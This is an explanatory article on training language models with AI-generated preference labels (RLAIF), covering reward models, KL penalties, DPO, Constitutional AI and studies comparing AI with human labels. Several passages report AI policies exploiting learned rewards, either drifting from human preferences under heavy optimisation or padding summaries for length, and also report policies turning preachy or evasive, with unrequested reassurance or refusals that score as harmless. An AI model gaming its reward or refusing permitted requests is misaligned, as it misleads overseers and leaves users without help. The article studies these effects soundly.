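# Training language models on AI-generated preference labels: transfer across language tasks and the effect of labeller bias

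## How one language model's judgments train another

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) trains a language model on the preferences of a second language model. It grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare two responses to the same prompt and the model being trained learns to produce more of what they prefer. RLAIF keeps this training procedure but replaces the human comparisons with the second model's. Developers apply either method after a model has learned to write from a large body of text. They use it for qualities that readers recognise easily but nobody can state as a formula, such as whether a summary keeps the point of the original.

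The labeller is the model that compares responses, and the policy is the model being trained. In reinforcement learning, a policy is whatever chooses the next action. For a language model, that action is the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. A preference pair consists of two responses to the same prompt and a label marking the better one.

The main attraction of AI labels is their low cost. Nathan Lambert, author of a textbook on RLHF, says they cost a fraction of what human labels do. His rule of thumb is that human preference data has high noise and low bias, while AI preference data has low noise and high bias. Noise means errors that favour no particular kind of response, and bias means consistently favouring some feature, such as length, more than people value it. Lambert notes in his course slides that academic researchers find the two kinds of data comparable, while the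 leading laboratories still guard their human data as a competitive advantage.

The statistical review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes AI feedback as replacing the human preference probability in RLHF with an AI one. RLHF learns from $P_{\text{human}}(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)$, the probability that a person prefers response $y_1$ to response $y_2$ given the prompt $x$. AI feedback uses $P_{\text{AI}}(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)$ instead. The result depends on how closely the AI probability matches the human one and on what training does with the difference.

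### From a prompt to a preference pair

The pipeline took its present shape at OpenAI, where Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained models of the GPT-3 family to summarise Reddit posts. Until then, developers had mostly trained summarisers to imitate human-written summaries. They graded the results with ROUGE, which measures word overlap with a reference text and correlates poorly with human judgment. Stiennon and colleagues instead collected 64,832 human comparisons between summaries and trained on those. People preferred the output of their 1.3-billion-parameter model to the human-written reference 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that was trained only by imitation. The models are long obsolete, but *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still presents the same stages as the standard pipeline.

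The process begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the developer trains a pretrained model to reproduce good examples of the task. Here, the examples are Reddit posts paired with the short summaries their writers added. One copy of the fine-tuned model becomes the starting point of the policy. The developer freezes another copy as the reference policy, which preserves how the model wrote before preference training.

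Next the fine-tuned model generates two responses to each prompt. These usually differ because the model samples tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities. The responses can also come from elsewhere. Stiennon and colleagues combined summaries from the current policy (the model being trained), baseline models and the original posters. It helps if the responses resemble the policy's own, though, because the model that learns from these pairs will later have to judge the policy's writing, and it will do that best on text similar to its training data.

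### Turning the labeller's answer into a label

In RLHF a person reads both responses and picks one, whereas in AI feedback the developer puts both into a prompt for the labeller. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024), the Google study that first compared the two sources of labels head to head, describes a prompt with four parts: a preamble that states the task, optional worked examples, the original text with the two candidates, and a closing stub such as "Preferred Summary=". The stub makes the next token the labeller's verdict. The short version of the preamble only tells the labeller to output 1 or 2 for the better summary. The long version first defines coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality, much as instructions to human annotators do.

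The developer does not need to let the labeller write its answer out. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so the program can look up the log-probabilities of the tokens "1" and "2", call them $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$, and rescale them so that they sum to one:

$$P(1) = \frac{e^{\ell_1}}{e^{\ell_1} + e^{\ell_2}}$$

Suppose the labeller gives "1" a probability of 0.42 and "2" a probability of 0.18, and spreads the rest over irrelevant tokens. Rescaling these two probabilities so that they sum to 1 gives 0.7 for the first response and 0.3 for the second.

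Language models tend to favour a response partly because of its position in the prompt, so Lee and colleagues have the labeller judge every pair twice, reversing the order the second time, and average the results. If response A scores 0.7 when it comes first and 0.5 when it comes second, its average is 0.6, which leaves 0.4 for response B. These two averages form a soft label, whereas a hard label would record only that A was preferred.

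Averaging a labeller's scores over both response orders cancels its position bias, but it can't show which response is better if the labeller judged only by position. If a labeller gives 0.9 to whichever response comes first, response A scores 0.9 in one order and 0.1 in the other, so its averaged label is 0.5. The pair then enters the training data as a tie, which is uninformative but harmless.

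Labellers can also reason before they answer. Lee and colleagues do this in two calls. The labeller first writes an explanation of which summary is better, then the program appends that explanation to the original prompt, adds the stub and reads off the probabilities as before. But the explanation usually names a winner, which pushes the probabilities close to 0 or 1 even when the case is unclear. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) had this problem in *Constitutional AI* and clamped the probabilities to between 40% and 60%, so that a probability of 98% entered training as 60%. Without the clamp, their policies learned to give more extreme responses. For labels without written reasoning, they found that soft labels worked much better than hard ones. They thought this was probably because the labeller's probabilities were fairly well calibrated, meaning that responses it favoured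 with 70% probability were the better ones about 70% of the time.

### The reward model

A few tens of thousands of labelled pairs cannot guide training alone, because the policy keeps producing responses that are not among them. The developer therefore fits a reward model to the pairs, which can then give any response to any prompt a single score. The reward model typically starts as a copy of the fine-tuned model, with one new layer on top that outputs the score.

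To get from comparisons to scores, the method assumes the Bradley–Terry model, an old statistical model of paired contests. Each response has a hidden score, and the probability that one beats another depends only on the gap between their scores. For hard labels the reward model then minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\big[\log \sigma(g)\big], \qquad g = r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)$$

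Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ is the response that won the comparison, $y_l$ is the one that lost, and $g$ is the gap between their scores. The reward model, with adjustable parameters $\phi$, gives response $y$ the score $r_\phi(x,y)$. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns a gap in scores into a probability between 0 and 1, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the dataset. The loss is small when the winner scores well above the loser and large when the loser scores higher.

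With a soft label, the formula gains a second term. If $p$ is the labelled probability that A is better, and $\Delta$ is A's score minus B's, the loss for that pair is $-[\,p \log \sigma(\Delta) + (1-p)\log \sigma(-\Delta)\,]$. This is smallest where $\sigma(\Delta) = p$, so training pushes the score gap to reflect the labeller's uncertainty as well as its choice. For the label of 0.6, the best gap is $\log(0.6/0.4)$, about 0.41, and a wider gap raises the loss. With a hard label on the same pair, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows.

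The loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt, so the scores are much less meaningful for comparing responses across prompts. Training the reward model is a form of distillation, in which a much smaller model learns to reproduce the labeller's judgments. The labeller has to judge each pair only once, and the reward model can then do the scoring, but the labeller's consistent errors are in the reward model's training data.

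### Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty

In the last stage, the policy generates a response to a prompt, the reward model scores the finished text, and the training algorithm uses the score to adjust the policy's parameters. Stiennon and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which was the usual choice for years. Lee and colleagues used REINFORCE, an older and simpler algorithm, with a second network that predicts the reward. The algorithm makes a response more probable if its reward is higher than predicted and less probable if it is lower. Over many thousands of responses, the policy shifts toward text that the reward model scores highly.

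Left alone it would shift too far. The objective therefore has a second term:

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

$\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the policy, with parameters $\theta$, gives response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the same quantity for the frozen reference policy. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart the two distributions are: it is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over responses that the policy generates, and it is zero when the two agree. The weight $\beta$ sets the price of moving away. In practice the algorithm subtracts $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ from the reward of each response. If training has made some response a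 hundred times more probable than it was under the reference policy, the logarithm is about 4.6, and with $\beta = 0.05$ the charge is 0.23. (Lee and colleagues write the objective a little differently, with the reward multiplied by $1-\beta$. At their setting of 0.05 this amounts to an ordinary $\beta$ of about 0.053.)

What $\beta$ does is easier to see from the objective's exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, take as their starting point:

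$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

The ideal policy $\pi^*$ is the reference policy with every response reweighted by its reward, and $Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. If two responses are equally likely under the reference policy and their scores differ by one point, the higher-scoring one is 2.7 times as likely as the other under the ideal policy at $\beta = 1$, and about 22,000 times as likely at $\beta = 0.1$. A small error in the reward model that barely changes the ideal policy under a strong penalty can therefore change it greatly under a weak one.

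Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for the penalty: it keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single type of response, and it keeps the policy's writing close to text on which the reward model has been reliable. They also trained policies at a range of $\beta$ values against an early reward model and had people compare the results with reference summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but with further optimisation human preferences diverged from the reward model's predictions and eventually became negatively correlated with them. That experiment used only human labels, so the problem comes with learned rewards in general, and an AI labeller adds its own errors.

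Stiennon and colleagues designed the steps to be repeated, with new comparisons of the improved policy's output used to train a new reward model. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes a similar process in current production systems, whose developers keep revising the preference data, prompts and reward models.

### Training without a reward model

Repeating the loop takes time, and without it the reward model goes stale: it learned from the writing of the initial policy and has to judge a policy that no longer writes that way. Lee and colleagues proposed a shortcut, direct scoring, in which the labeller itself supplies the reward during training. The prompt tells the labeller to rate one response from 1 to 10. As with the pairwise labels, the program ignores any written answer and reads the probabilities of the ten score tokens, rescales them to sum to one and takes the weighted average:

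$$s(y \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{10} i \, P(i \mid y, x)$$

If the labeller assigns probability 0.5 to a score of 7, 0.3 to 8 and 0.2 to 9, the average score is $s = 3.5 + 2.4 + 1.8 = 7.7$. Using this average instead of the most probable score, 7, lets the program distinguish between two responses that would both have received a 7. The program then converts the score to a scale from −1 to 1. If the conversion is linear, with 1 becoming −1 and 10 becoming 1, the reward is $2 \times (7.7-1)/9 - 1$, or about 0.49. This reward replaces $r_\phi$ in the objective.

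The drawback is that the labeller has to run on every response the policy generates, perhaps hundreds of thousands of times, which favours a small labeller or a large budget. Budgets have evidently grown, since *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) uses a labeller that reasons at length before each score. It keeps the same objective and KL penalty, and lets the labeller judge responses singly, in pairs or in whole lists. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, report that DeepSeek-V4's training replaces separate scalar reward models with a version of the policy that grades against a rubric, a list of written criteria, and that the Kimi K2 and K3 models also learned from language-model judges.

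Calibration also matters more with direct scoring, because the labeller's score is used directly in training. Agnihotri and Kapoor measured calibration on 25,600 answers that a small policy gave to mathematics problems during training. For a 27-billion-parameter labeller whose token probabilities supplied the score, stated confidence and actual correctness differed by 0.141 on average, even after a correction fitted on labelled examples. For a version of the same model with an output layer trained for the purpose, the gap was 0.074. The second system is their own company's product, and the mathematics problems have right answers, so the figures are weak evidence about summaries or dialogue, where quality is a matter of taste. Still, they contrast with the fairly good calibration that Bai and colleagues reported in 2022, and a developer would be unwise to assume that a new labeller is well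 calibrated.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, drops the separate reward model by a different route and does away with reinforcement learning too. It rearranges the exact solution above, in which the ideal policy is the reference policy reweighted by reward, to express the reward in terms of the policy: $r(x,y) = \beta \log\big(\pi^*(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big) + \beta \log Z(x)$. The awkward term $Z(x)$, a sum over every possible response, is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry model, which uses only the difference between two scores. Substituting the rest into the reward-model loss gives $-\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\big)$, averaged over the preference pairs,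 which the developer can minimise directly on the policy. Each update makes the winning response more probable and the losing one less so, and pairs that the policy currently ranks the wrong way round have the most influence. The derivation doesn't depend on who labelled the pairs, so AI labels can be used without changing the method. However, the original version learns from a fixed set of pairs, so it cannot adapt as the policy's writing changes. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026) lists later variants, including some that gather new pairs from the current policy and one that needs no reference policy.

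### Constitutional AI

Bai and colleagues were the first to train a policy this way, and they coined the name RLAIF. They wanted to train an assistant to decline harmful requests without becoming evasive, using no human labels for harm. Human guidance on harm instead consisted of 16 short written principles, called the "constitution", and a few worked examples.

The work had a supervised stage and a reinforcement-learning stage. In the supervised stage, an assistant trained only to be helpful answered 182,831 prompts designed to provoke harmful replies. People had written 42,496 of these prompts, and a language model had written the rest. The assistant then criticised and rewrote each answer four times, using a randomly chosen principle each time. A pretrained model was fine-tuned on the rewritten answers, mixed with ordinary helpful ones, to produce the starting policy for the second stage.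 In that stage, the policy generated two responses to each provoking prompt, labelled (A) and (B), and a labeller, usually a plain pretrained model, chose between them using a principle picked at random for each pair. The probabilities it assigned to the two options became soft labels for training a reward model. Varying the principle made the reward model noticeably more robust than using a single one.

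The reward model learned from 182,831 AI comparisons for harmlessness and 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, so the policy reflected both AI and human feedback. Policies trained for too long became preachy and added stock reassurance to their answers, telling users "you are valid, valued, and cared for".

Crowdworkers judged the resulting assistant more harmless than one that Bai and colleagues had trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness. This difference can't be attributed to the AI labels alone. The AI-feedback policy started from the model fine-tuned on rewritten answers, while the other started from a plain pretrained model. The instructions to workers had also changed. When the human harm labels were collected, workers simply chose the less harmful response, which probably rewarded evasion, whereas workers in the final test were told to mark evasive answers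 down. Lee and colleagues criticise *Constitutional AI* more generally for not directly comparing the two kinds of feedback, and give this as the reason for their own study.

### Labeller agreement and win rate

A direct comparison needs a way to grade the labels and a way to grade the policy that comes out of them. Labeller agreement does the first. It is the share of preference pairs on which the labeller picks the response that the human annotator picked:

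$$\text{agreement} = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D} \mathbb{1}\big[\text{labeller's choice}_i = \text{human's choice}_i\big]$$

$D$ is the number of pairs, and $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the choices match and 0 otherwise. Each soft label is first converted to a choice of the more probable option, so 0.6 against 0.4 counts the same as 0.99 against 0.01. Random guessing would score 50%. The realistic ceiling is well below 100% because people also disagree with one another. In Stiennon and colleagues' summary data, researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time and hired annotators agreed with researchers 77% of the time, so a labeller in that range does about as well as another person would.

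Agreement measures how often a labeller errs, but not whether its errors lean in one direction. If one labeller misjudges a quarter of the pairs at random and another misjudges a quarter because it always picks the longer response, both score 75%. This matters for training because only the second labeller's errors give the policy a consistent pattern to learn, which is to write longer responses.

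Win rate measures the quality of the finished policy. Judges compare two policies' responses to the same prompts, and one policy's win rate over the other is the share of comparisons in which they prefer its response, so 50% means a draw. Lee and colleagues used human judges for their headline figures, who ranked the responses without ties. A win rate depends on the opponent. Two policies that beat the fine-tuned starting model by similar margins might still differ when compared directly, so a test of human against AI labels should include that comparison as well. Win rates also depend on the judges' habits. Stiennon and colleagues noticed that their policies had learned to write longer summaries and that readers tend to reward length. When they adjusted for length, their larger model's win rate over the human-written references fell by about five points, to roughly 65%.

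## The first comparisons with human feedback: summaries and dialogue

Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google released the first version of *RLAIF* in September 2023. It compared AI and human labels on summarisation only, and they left other language tasks to future work. A revision added helpful dialogue, where an assistant should answer as informatively as it can, and harmless dialogue, where it should avoid giving a dangerous answer. In the revision's abstract, Lee and colleagues claimed that AI feedback performs comparably to human feedback or better. In the abstract of the final version, published at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2024, they claimed only comparable performance.

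### How the comparison worked

Lee and colleagues varied the labels and tried to hold everything else fixed. For each task, they took response pairs that people had already labelled and had PaLM 2 Large, from Google's 2023 model family, label them again. They trained one reward model on the human labels and another on the AI labels, then trained one policy against each. Both reward models and both policies started from the same version of PaLM 2 Extra-Small, a much smaller model. All of these models are now obsolete, so the figures below are historical.

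The summary pairs came from the Reddit data of Stiennon and colleagues. The dialogue pairs came from Anthropic, whose annotators had compared two replies to the same conversation. The annotators picked the more informative and honest reply in the helpful pairs and the safer one in the harmless pairs. The baseline for summaries was PaLM 2 Extra-Small after fine-tuning on Reddit summaries. For dialogue, it was a general version of the model that Google had already trained to follow instructions.

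The human labels were hard and the AI labels were soft, so they differed in format as well as source. Since Bai and colleagues got better results with soft labels, part of whatever AI feedback achieved here may be due to the soft format.

Lee and colleagues compared the finished policies by showing people prompts held out of training, with one response from each policy. Three raters judged each item. For summaries and helpful dialogue, they ranked the responses, and the win rates come from these rankings. Ranking worked badly for harmless dialogue because many responses were equally safe, so raters marked each response separately as harmless or harmful. The harmless rate is the share of responses they marked harmless.

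### What the raters preferred

In the table of win rates, "same-size labeller" means that a version of PaLM 2 Extra-Small supplied the labels instead of PaLM 2 Large. That smaller model also did the direct scoring on summaries.

| Comparison | Summaries | Helpful dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| AI feedback over baseline | 71% | 63% |
| Human feedback over baseline | 73% | 64% |
| AI feedback over human feedback | 50% | 52% |
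| Same-size labeller over baseline | 68% | not reported |
| Direct scoring over baseline | 74% | 66% |

On both tasks, the policies trained on AI feedback and on human feedback beat the baseline by nearly the same margin, and raters who compared their outputs directly had no clear preference. Raters preferred the AI-feedback policy's summaries to the Reddit posters' own 79% of the time, and the human-feedback policy's summaries 80% of the time.

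Lee and colleagues also read summaries from both policies and found most of them similar. Where they differed, the human-feedback policy sometimes invented plausible details, such as giving the poster's age as 20 when the post mentioned no age. The AI-feedback policy sometimes wrote less coherently, with run-on sentences. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) repeats both observations, but Lee and colleagues did not count how often either fault occurred. The AI-feedback policy also made a factual error in their showcase example. The post describes a computer bought for 5,000 kroner and a monitor for about 2,000, but the summary gives 7,000 kroner as the computer's price.

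Harmless dialogue is the only task on which the human-feedback and AI-feedback policies clearly differed. Raters marked 64% of the baseline's responses harmless, compared with 76% of the human-feedback policy's and 88% of the AI-feedback policy's. The difference between the two trained policies is statistically significant, and AI labels produced twice the gain over the baseline that human labels did.

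The harmless rate takes no account of usefulness, so the higher score for the AI labels does not show that they produced a better policy overall. A policy that refused every request could score close to 100%, and Bai and colleagues had already struggled with evasiveness. The format of the labels may also matter more here than elsewhere. An annotator who sees two equally safe replies still has to pick one, so the hard label records a preference that hardly exists, whereas the AI labeller can divide its probability evenly. For harmlessness, Lee and colleagues also used a prompt without written reasoning. Reasoning tends to push a labeller's probabilities toward 0 or 1, so these were probably the softest labels in the study. This explanation is a guess, and testing it would take another run with the AI labels rounded to hard ones.

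### Correcting for length

The summaries shown to raters averaged 164 characters for the policy trained on AI feedback, 161 for the one trained on human feedback and 132 for the baseline. The trained policies' win rates of 71% and 73% over the baseline may therefore be partly due to length, as with Stiennon and colleagues' policies.

To estimate how much, Lee and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to the raters' choices, separately for each policy:

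$$P(\text{policy's summary preferred}) = \sigma(a + b\,\ell)$$

Here $\ell$ is the length of the policy's summary divided by the length of the baseline's summary of the same post, $\sigma$ is the same function as in the reward-model loss, and $a$ and $b$ are the fitted constants. Setting $\ell = 1$ gives the predicted win rate for summaries of equal length, which was 59% for AI feedback and 61% for human feedback. Adjusting for length therefore removed more than half of each method's lead over the baseline, measured from an even 50%. AI feedback's lead fell from 21 points to 9, and human feedback's from 23 to 11.

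The correction is rough because it assumes that a simple curve captures how length affects raters, and it doesn't separate padding from useful detail. Lee and colleagues say that training all the policies to write summaries of similar length would be a sounder test. Length is a much smaller problem for the comparison between AI and human feedback, because the summaries from those two policies differed in length by only three characters on average.

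Length mattered even more on a fourth dataset, Stanford Human Preferences, whose labels come from votes on Reddit comments. After the same correction for length, neither AI feedback nor human feedback improved meaningfully on the baseline. Lee and colleagues report this in one sentence, and it is easy to miss beside the three tasks where preference training worked. Because both kinds of feedback failed, the result isn't evidence against AI labels in particular.

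### Smaller labellers and direct scoring

In the main experiment the labeller was far larger than the policy, so AI feedback might have worked only because a strong model was teaching a weak one. The same-size experiment tests this. PaLM 2 Extra-Small agreed with the human annotators on only 62.7% of the summary pairs, compared with 73.8% for PaLM 2 Small and 78.0% for PaLM 2 Large. The order of the responses also influenced smaller labellers more. Even so, the policy trained on the Extra-Small labels beat the baseline 68% of the time, compared with 71% for the policy trained on the large labeller's labels. The difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07).

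Labeller agreement fell by 15 points but the win rate fell by only three, probably because many of the small labeller's errors favoured no particular kind of summary. Averaging over both orders of the summaries cancels the positional errors, and a reward model trained on tens of thousands of pairs can learn a weak but consistent signal despite random mistakes.

An experiment with deliberately corrupted labels supports this reading. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) trained a very small model to continue film reviews in a positive tone. The experiment flipped 40% of the preference labels at random, then restored the correct label on a fifth of the pairs, which left about a third of the labels wrong. A policy trained on this mixture with DPO still beat its starting model 84% of the time, compared with 96% for a policy trained only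 on correct labels. The random errors reduced the improvement, but most of it remained. The experiment did not test errors that all lean the same way, which are a separate problem.

In the same-size experiment, the labeller and the policy were different versions of PaLM 2 Extra-Small. The labeller was a general instruction-following version, while the policy had been fine-tuned on Reddit summaries. The summaries in the training pairs came from OpenAI's models. Lee and colleagues therefore declined to call this self-improvement. In the final version of the paper, they also reported a gain over the baseline when the labeller was the exact same checkpoint, or saved copy of the model, as the policy at the start of training.

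Direct scoring did better still with a labeller of that size. Its policy beat the summarisation baseline 74% of the time, compared with 68% for the policy trained through a reward model, and raters preferred it to that policy in 60% of direct comparisons. Lee and colleagues suggest that the reward model loses some of the labeller's information. On summaries, 74% is also the highest win rate over the baseline in the table, but human feedback reached 73%, and the one-point gap doesn't justify ranking direct scoring higher because the two results come from separate comparisons with the baseline.

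### How to ask the labeller

Lee and colleagues chose the prompt for each task by measuring labeller agreement. They varied the preamble (short or long), the number of worked examples, and whether the labeller reasoned in writing first. The table shows some of their results for PaLM 2 Large.

| Prompt | Summaries | Helpful dialogue | Harmless dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short preamble | 76.1% | 67.8% | 69.4% |
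| Short preamble, two examples | 75.7% | 66.8% | 72.1% |
| Short preamble, reasoning | 77.5% | 69.1% | 70.6% |
| Long preamble | 77.4% | 67.6% | 70.1% |
| Long preamble, reasoning | 78.0% | 67.8% | 70.1% |
| Long preamble, eight examples | 69.8% | not tested | not tested |

No single prompt was best for all three tasks. The best prompt for summaries used the long preamble and written reasoning, the best for helpful dialogue used the short preamble and reasoning, and the best for harmless dialogue used the short preamble and two examples. The harmlessness prompt also reversed the question, asking which response was *more* harmful. Lee and colleagues think detailed instructions help with summaries because judging a summary is complicated, whereas most readers, and apparently most labellers, have an intuitive sense of what is helpful or harmful.

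Surprisingly, worked examples helped the labeller only with harmlessness, although language models usually do better on a task after seeing a few solved cases. On summaries, eight examples lowered its agreement with human preferences by more than seven points. A poor choice of examples doesn't seem to explain this. In ten further trials on summaries, each with one randomly chosen example, the best result only equalled the 76.1% that the labeller reached without any. Asking the labeller for 16 different explanations and averaging its verdicts also lowered agreement, from 78.0% to 76.2% when the explanations varied a little and to 72.8% when they varied a lot, perhaps because the more random explanations were worse.

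Most of the other differences in the table are small. With 2,851 summary pairs in the test, an agreement of 78% has a 95% margin of error of about 1.5 points. Comparing prompts on the same pairs is somewhat more precise, but the score of the best of eleven prompts will slightly overstate its true agreement. Small gains may still be worth having, since Lee and colleagues found that raters preferred a policy trained on the 78.0% labels to one trained on the 76.1% labels.

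Comparisons between tasks are less reliable. The best figures are 78.0% for summaries, 69.1% for helpfulness and 72.1% for harmlessness, but some of the labeller's apparent advantage on summaries comes from how the test pairs were chosen. Lee and colleagues tested the summary prompts only on pairs where the annotator had been confident, with a rating at either end of the scale, and they didn't filter the dialogue pairs this way. Confident choices tend to be the easy ones. The published figures don't show how much of the gap is due to the filter.

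The same filter weakens another comparison. Lee and colleagues set their 78.0% beside the 73–77% agreement among people in the summary data and conclude that the labeller does well in absolute terms. It probably does, but the labeller's test left out the pairs on which annotators were least sure, so the two figures may not describe equally hard choices. (The filter applied only to this test. The reward model learned from all the training pairs, including the doubtful ones.)

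### What "on par" can mean here

The study's failure to find a difference between human and AI feedback does not show that they perform equally well. Its first version used 1,200 ratings. If these are independent, the two-point gap between 71% and 73% has a margin of error of about 3.6 points either way. The data are then consistent with anything from human feedback being more than five points better to AI feedback being slightly better. The direct comparison is more informative because a 50% win rate on the same number of ratings has a margin of about three points. Both margins should be wider if several ratings concern the same post. Human labels are unlikely to have a large advantage on these summaries, but a modest one is plausible.

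The study's side experiments also suggest how uncertain these results are. In the test of better labels, an AI-feedback policy trained with a set-up similar to the main one beat the baseline 67% of the time, compared with 71% in the main result. In an experiment on mixing human and AI labels, the policy trained only on human labels beat it 74% of the time. After length correction, these win rates were 63% for AI feedback and 67% for human feedback, compared with 59% and 61% in the main results. Repeating roughly the same experiment therefore changed the results by more than the original two-point gap between AI and human feedback.

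The choice of checkpoints may also have affected the comparison. Training produces a series of checkpoints, and Lee and colleagues relied partly on a language model's judgment to choose which version of each policy to show the human raters. If that model's preferences resembled the labeller's, the choice could have favoured the AI-feedback policy. It could also have helped the human-feedback policy by excluding checkpoints with flaws that any judge would notice.

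The human preference labels in this study came from existing public datasets, which other companies had collected for their own models. A developer who pays carefully trained annotators to label new responses from the policy itself might get more out of human feedback than this study did. Lee and colleagues regard trained human experts as the gold standard in fields such as medicine and law.

The result also covers a narrow range of conditions. The labeller, reward models and policies all came from one model family, the text was in English, and responses were at most 128 tokens long (roughly a hundred words). A labeller that can compare two short summaries of a Reddit post may do worse with long documents, where errors are harder to find.

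If AI and human labels are about equally good, the choice between them depends on cost. Lee and colleagues estimated that an AI label cost about $0.06 at GPT-4's 2023 rates, counting both orders of each pair, while a human label from Google's own annotation service cost about $0.67. They left out the cost of training annotators and setting up the labeller. The difference is about tenfold, so AI labels would still be cheaper if the estimate were well off, and they would be attractive even if they were slightly worse.

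### Later work on the same data

Later studies have used the same Reddit and Anthropic data, but their designs differ too much from Lee and colleagues' to confirm or overturn that result directly. Xia and colleagues' summary and dialogue experiments look like the closest match. They use both datasets and a newer model, Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters. But their "AI" labels are human labels flipped at random, as in the film-review experiment, and GPT-4o mini judges the finished policies. The results are therefore evidence about correcting label errors and don't show how well a real AI labeller performs.

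In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft had a general-purpose language model label both datasets and compared its labels with the human ones. The AI labels alone fell short, but human corrections amounting to 6–7% of the usual annotation effort brought them up to the quality of full human labelling. This result isn't directly comparable with Lee and colleagues' seemingly more favourable finding, because the two studies used different tests. When human labels are treated as correct, every disagreement counts against the AI labeller, even where the human annotator made a mistake. Lee and colleagues instead asked new raters which policy wrote better, and an AI labeller can do as well as the annotators on that test while often disagreeing with them. Policies trained on Xu and colleagues' corrected labels outperformed policies trained on the full set of human labels, which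 suggests that the human labels also contained errors.

*HRLAIF* (2024), a study of open-ended assistants, found that basic AI feedback made people prefer the model's output, even though it somewhat lowered the quality of the responses.

The training method may matter as much as the labels. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) replaces the human labels on Anthropic's dialogue data with labels from a probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations instead of prompting it for a verdict. In a small human evaluation, policies trained with DPO did worse on the probe's labels than on the human labels. With identity preference optimisation (IPO), a relative of DPO that does not rely on the Bradley–Terry model, they did better on the probe's labels. The study attributes the difference to DPO's greater sensitivity to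 label noise. The sample was small and a probe is not a prompted labeller, but the reversal is a reason to be cautious about general conclusions on AI labels. Lee and colleagues compared AI and human labels under a single family of reinforcement-learning algorithms, so the tie they found may not carry over to DPO.

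## Open-ended tasks: instruction following, writing and specialist advice

Lee and colleagues trained a separate policy for each task, each with its own labelling prompt. But a general assistant has to handle requests of every kind, from drafting a letter to explaining a blood test. In 2023 developers began collecting AI labels on large mixed sets of instructions to train one policy on all of them. This makes labelling harder, because the labeller has to judge poems and medical answers by very different criteria.

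### UltraFeedback and Zephyr

*UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) introduced the dataset that made training on AI-generated preference labels practical outside the large companies. It took 63,967 instructions from six public datasets. Four models responded to each instruction, drawn at random from a pool of 17 that ranged from small open models to GPT-4. The pool included several sizes of the same model family so that a family's writing style would appear in both good and bad responses. Otherwise, a reward model could learn to recognise the style instead of the quality.

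GPT-4 then rated every response from 1 to 5 on four aspects: instruction following, truthfulness, honesty about uncertainty, and helpfulness. The prompt defined each score and required a written reason for each rating. It also showed all four responses at once so that GPT-4 would judge them by the same standard. Each response's overall score was the average of its four ratings.

A reward model trained only on these scores agreed with human choices on 66.8% of pairs, averaged over four human-labelled datasets. Adding human labels from three of those datasets to the training data raised the average to 71.0%. Agreement on the fourth dataset barely changed, from 65.1% to 65.2%, so the human labels seem to have helped mainly on the kinds of text they came from.

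Cui and colleagues used the reward model and PPO to train UltraLM, a chat model with 13 billion parameters. With GPT-4 as the judge, its average win rate against older OpenAI models on three sets of instructions rose from 53% to 70%. But GPT-4 had also supplied the labels, so this figure partly measures how well UltraLM had learned GPT-4's preferences. Three students also compared a sample of the responses. On the 266 pairs where at least two of them agreed, their average win rate for UltraLM was 64%, against GPT-4's 67%. But on one set of conversational prompts, GPT-4 gave UltraLM the win 61% of the time and the students only 46%, while on a set of more complex instructions the students gave it the win more often (68% against 57%). Both GPT-4 and the students preferred UltraLM on writing tasks.

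Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023), in *Zephyr*, got similar gains with much less machinery. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B, a small open model, on about 200,000 dialogues that GPT-3.5 had generated, and then ran DPO on UltraFeedback. To turn ratings into preference pairs, they took the response with the highest average as the winner and one of the other three at random as the loser. (This conversion isn't innocent. In *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), the ratings of two responses disagreed with a direct ranking of the same two in 60% of comparisons, for people and language models alike.)

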